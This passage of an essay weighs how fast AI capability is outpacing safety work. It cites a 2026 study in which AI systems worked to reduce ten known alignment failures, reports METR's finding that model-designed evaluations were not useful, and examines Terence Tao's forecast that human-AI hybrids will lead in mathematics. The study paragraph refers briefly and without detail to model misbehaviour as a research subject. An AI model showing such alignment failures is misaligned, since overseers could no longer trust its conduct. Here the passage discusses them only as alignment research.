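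In Amdahl's terms, building institutions is part of the work that AI doesn't speed up. If it takes two years to set up an organisation that can test a company's models and stop a release, the whole job won't fit into 12 months even if research runs a thousand times faster. This is an argument, not a measurement, and AI might help people build institutions faster. METR's estimate doesn't contradict the argument, because METR measured how quickly models get better at well-defined tasks. Both could be right, in which case AI would become more capable much faster than anyone could make it safe.

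AI can already do some alignment research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) had AI systems work on ten known kinds of misbehaviour and compared them with 28 people, each with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and a paper on the relevant failure. The systems could reduce these failures, but somebody had already described each one and found a way to measure it. The paper warns that the results may not carry over to open-ended research. It also did not test whether the improvements would survive a lot of further training on other tasks.

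METR's tests from November suggest that people still add judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful, Newsroom America reports, citing *MIT Technology Review*. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing an evaluation means deciding what is worth measuring and what a result would mean, which is close to choosing a framing. METR's staff may have been hard to please, and models improve quickly, but the same models were setting records in mathematics.

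### How long will hybrids lead?

Tao made the best-known forecast in favour of the human integrator in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in early 2026. He expected that "hybrid human plus AIs will dominate mathematics for a lot longer", as Hvylya reports. He thought AI could try thousands of approaches and never miss an obscure technique, but that it relied on trial and error. Two mathematicians can take a half-formed idea, see it fail, change it and keep the part that worked. When an AI got stuck, he said, it couldn't find a useful intermediate point, keep that progress and continue from there.

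Tao declined to name a year in which AI working alone would account for most progress, because he thought this would require further breakthroughs whose timing nobody could predict. In the meantime, he wanted mathematicians to give AI very broad classes of problems instead of one or two deep ones, so that it could make all the easy observations in a new field and identify the hard parts for people to work on.

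Tao's reason, that AI couldn't build on partial progress, has held up as poorly as his comparison with jumping robots. A system with that limitation would be very unlikely to find the long proofs that AI produced in the autumn. His advice about broad classes of problems looks better, since OpenAI used a very similar approach to get the results it released on 372 problems.

The forecast could still turn out partly right. Chess engines could beat the best human player in 1997, and people could still add something to the engines' play for another decade. A mathematician chose the direction for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which came a month after an AI had found the 3-SAT algorithm by itself. For now, a strong mathematician with a strong model may well do better than the model alone, at least on the hardest problems. But chess engines improved gradually over that decade, whereas AI took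 less than a year to go from helping Ryu with one proof to solving problems that nobody had expected to see solved for decades.
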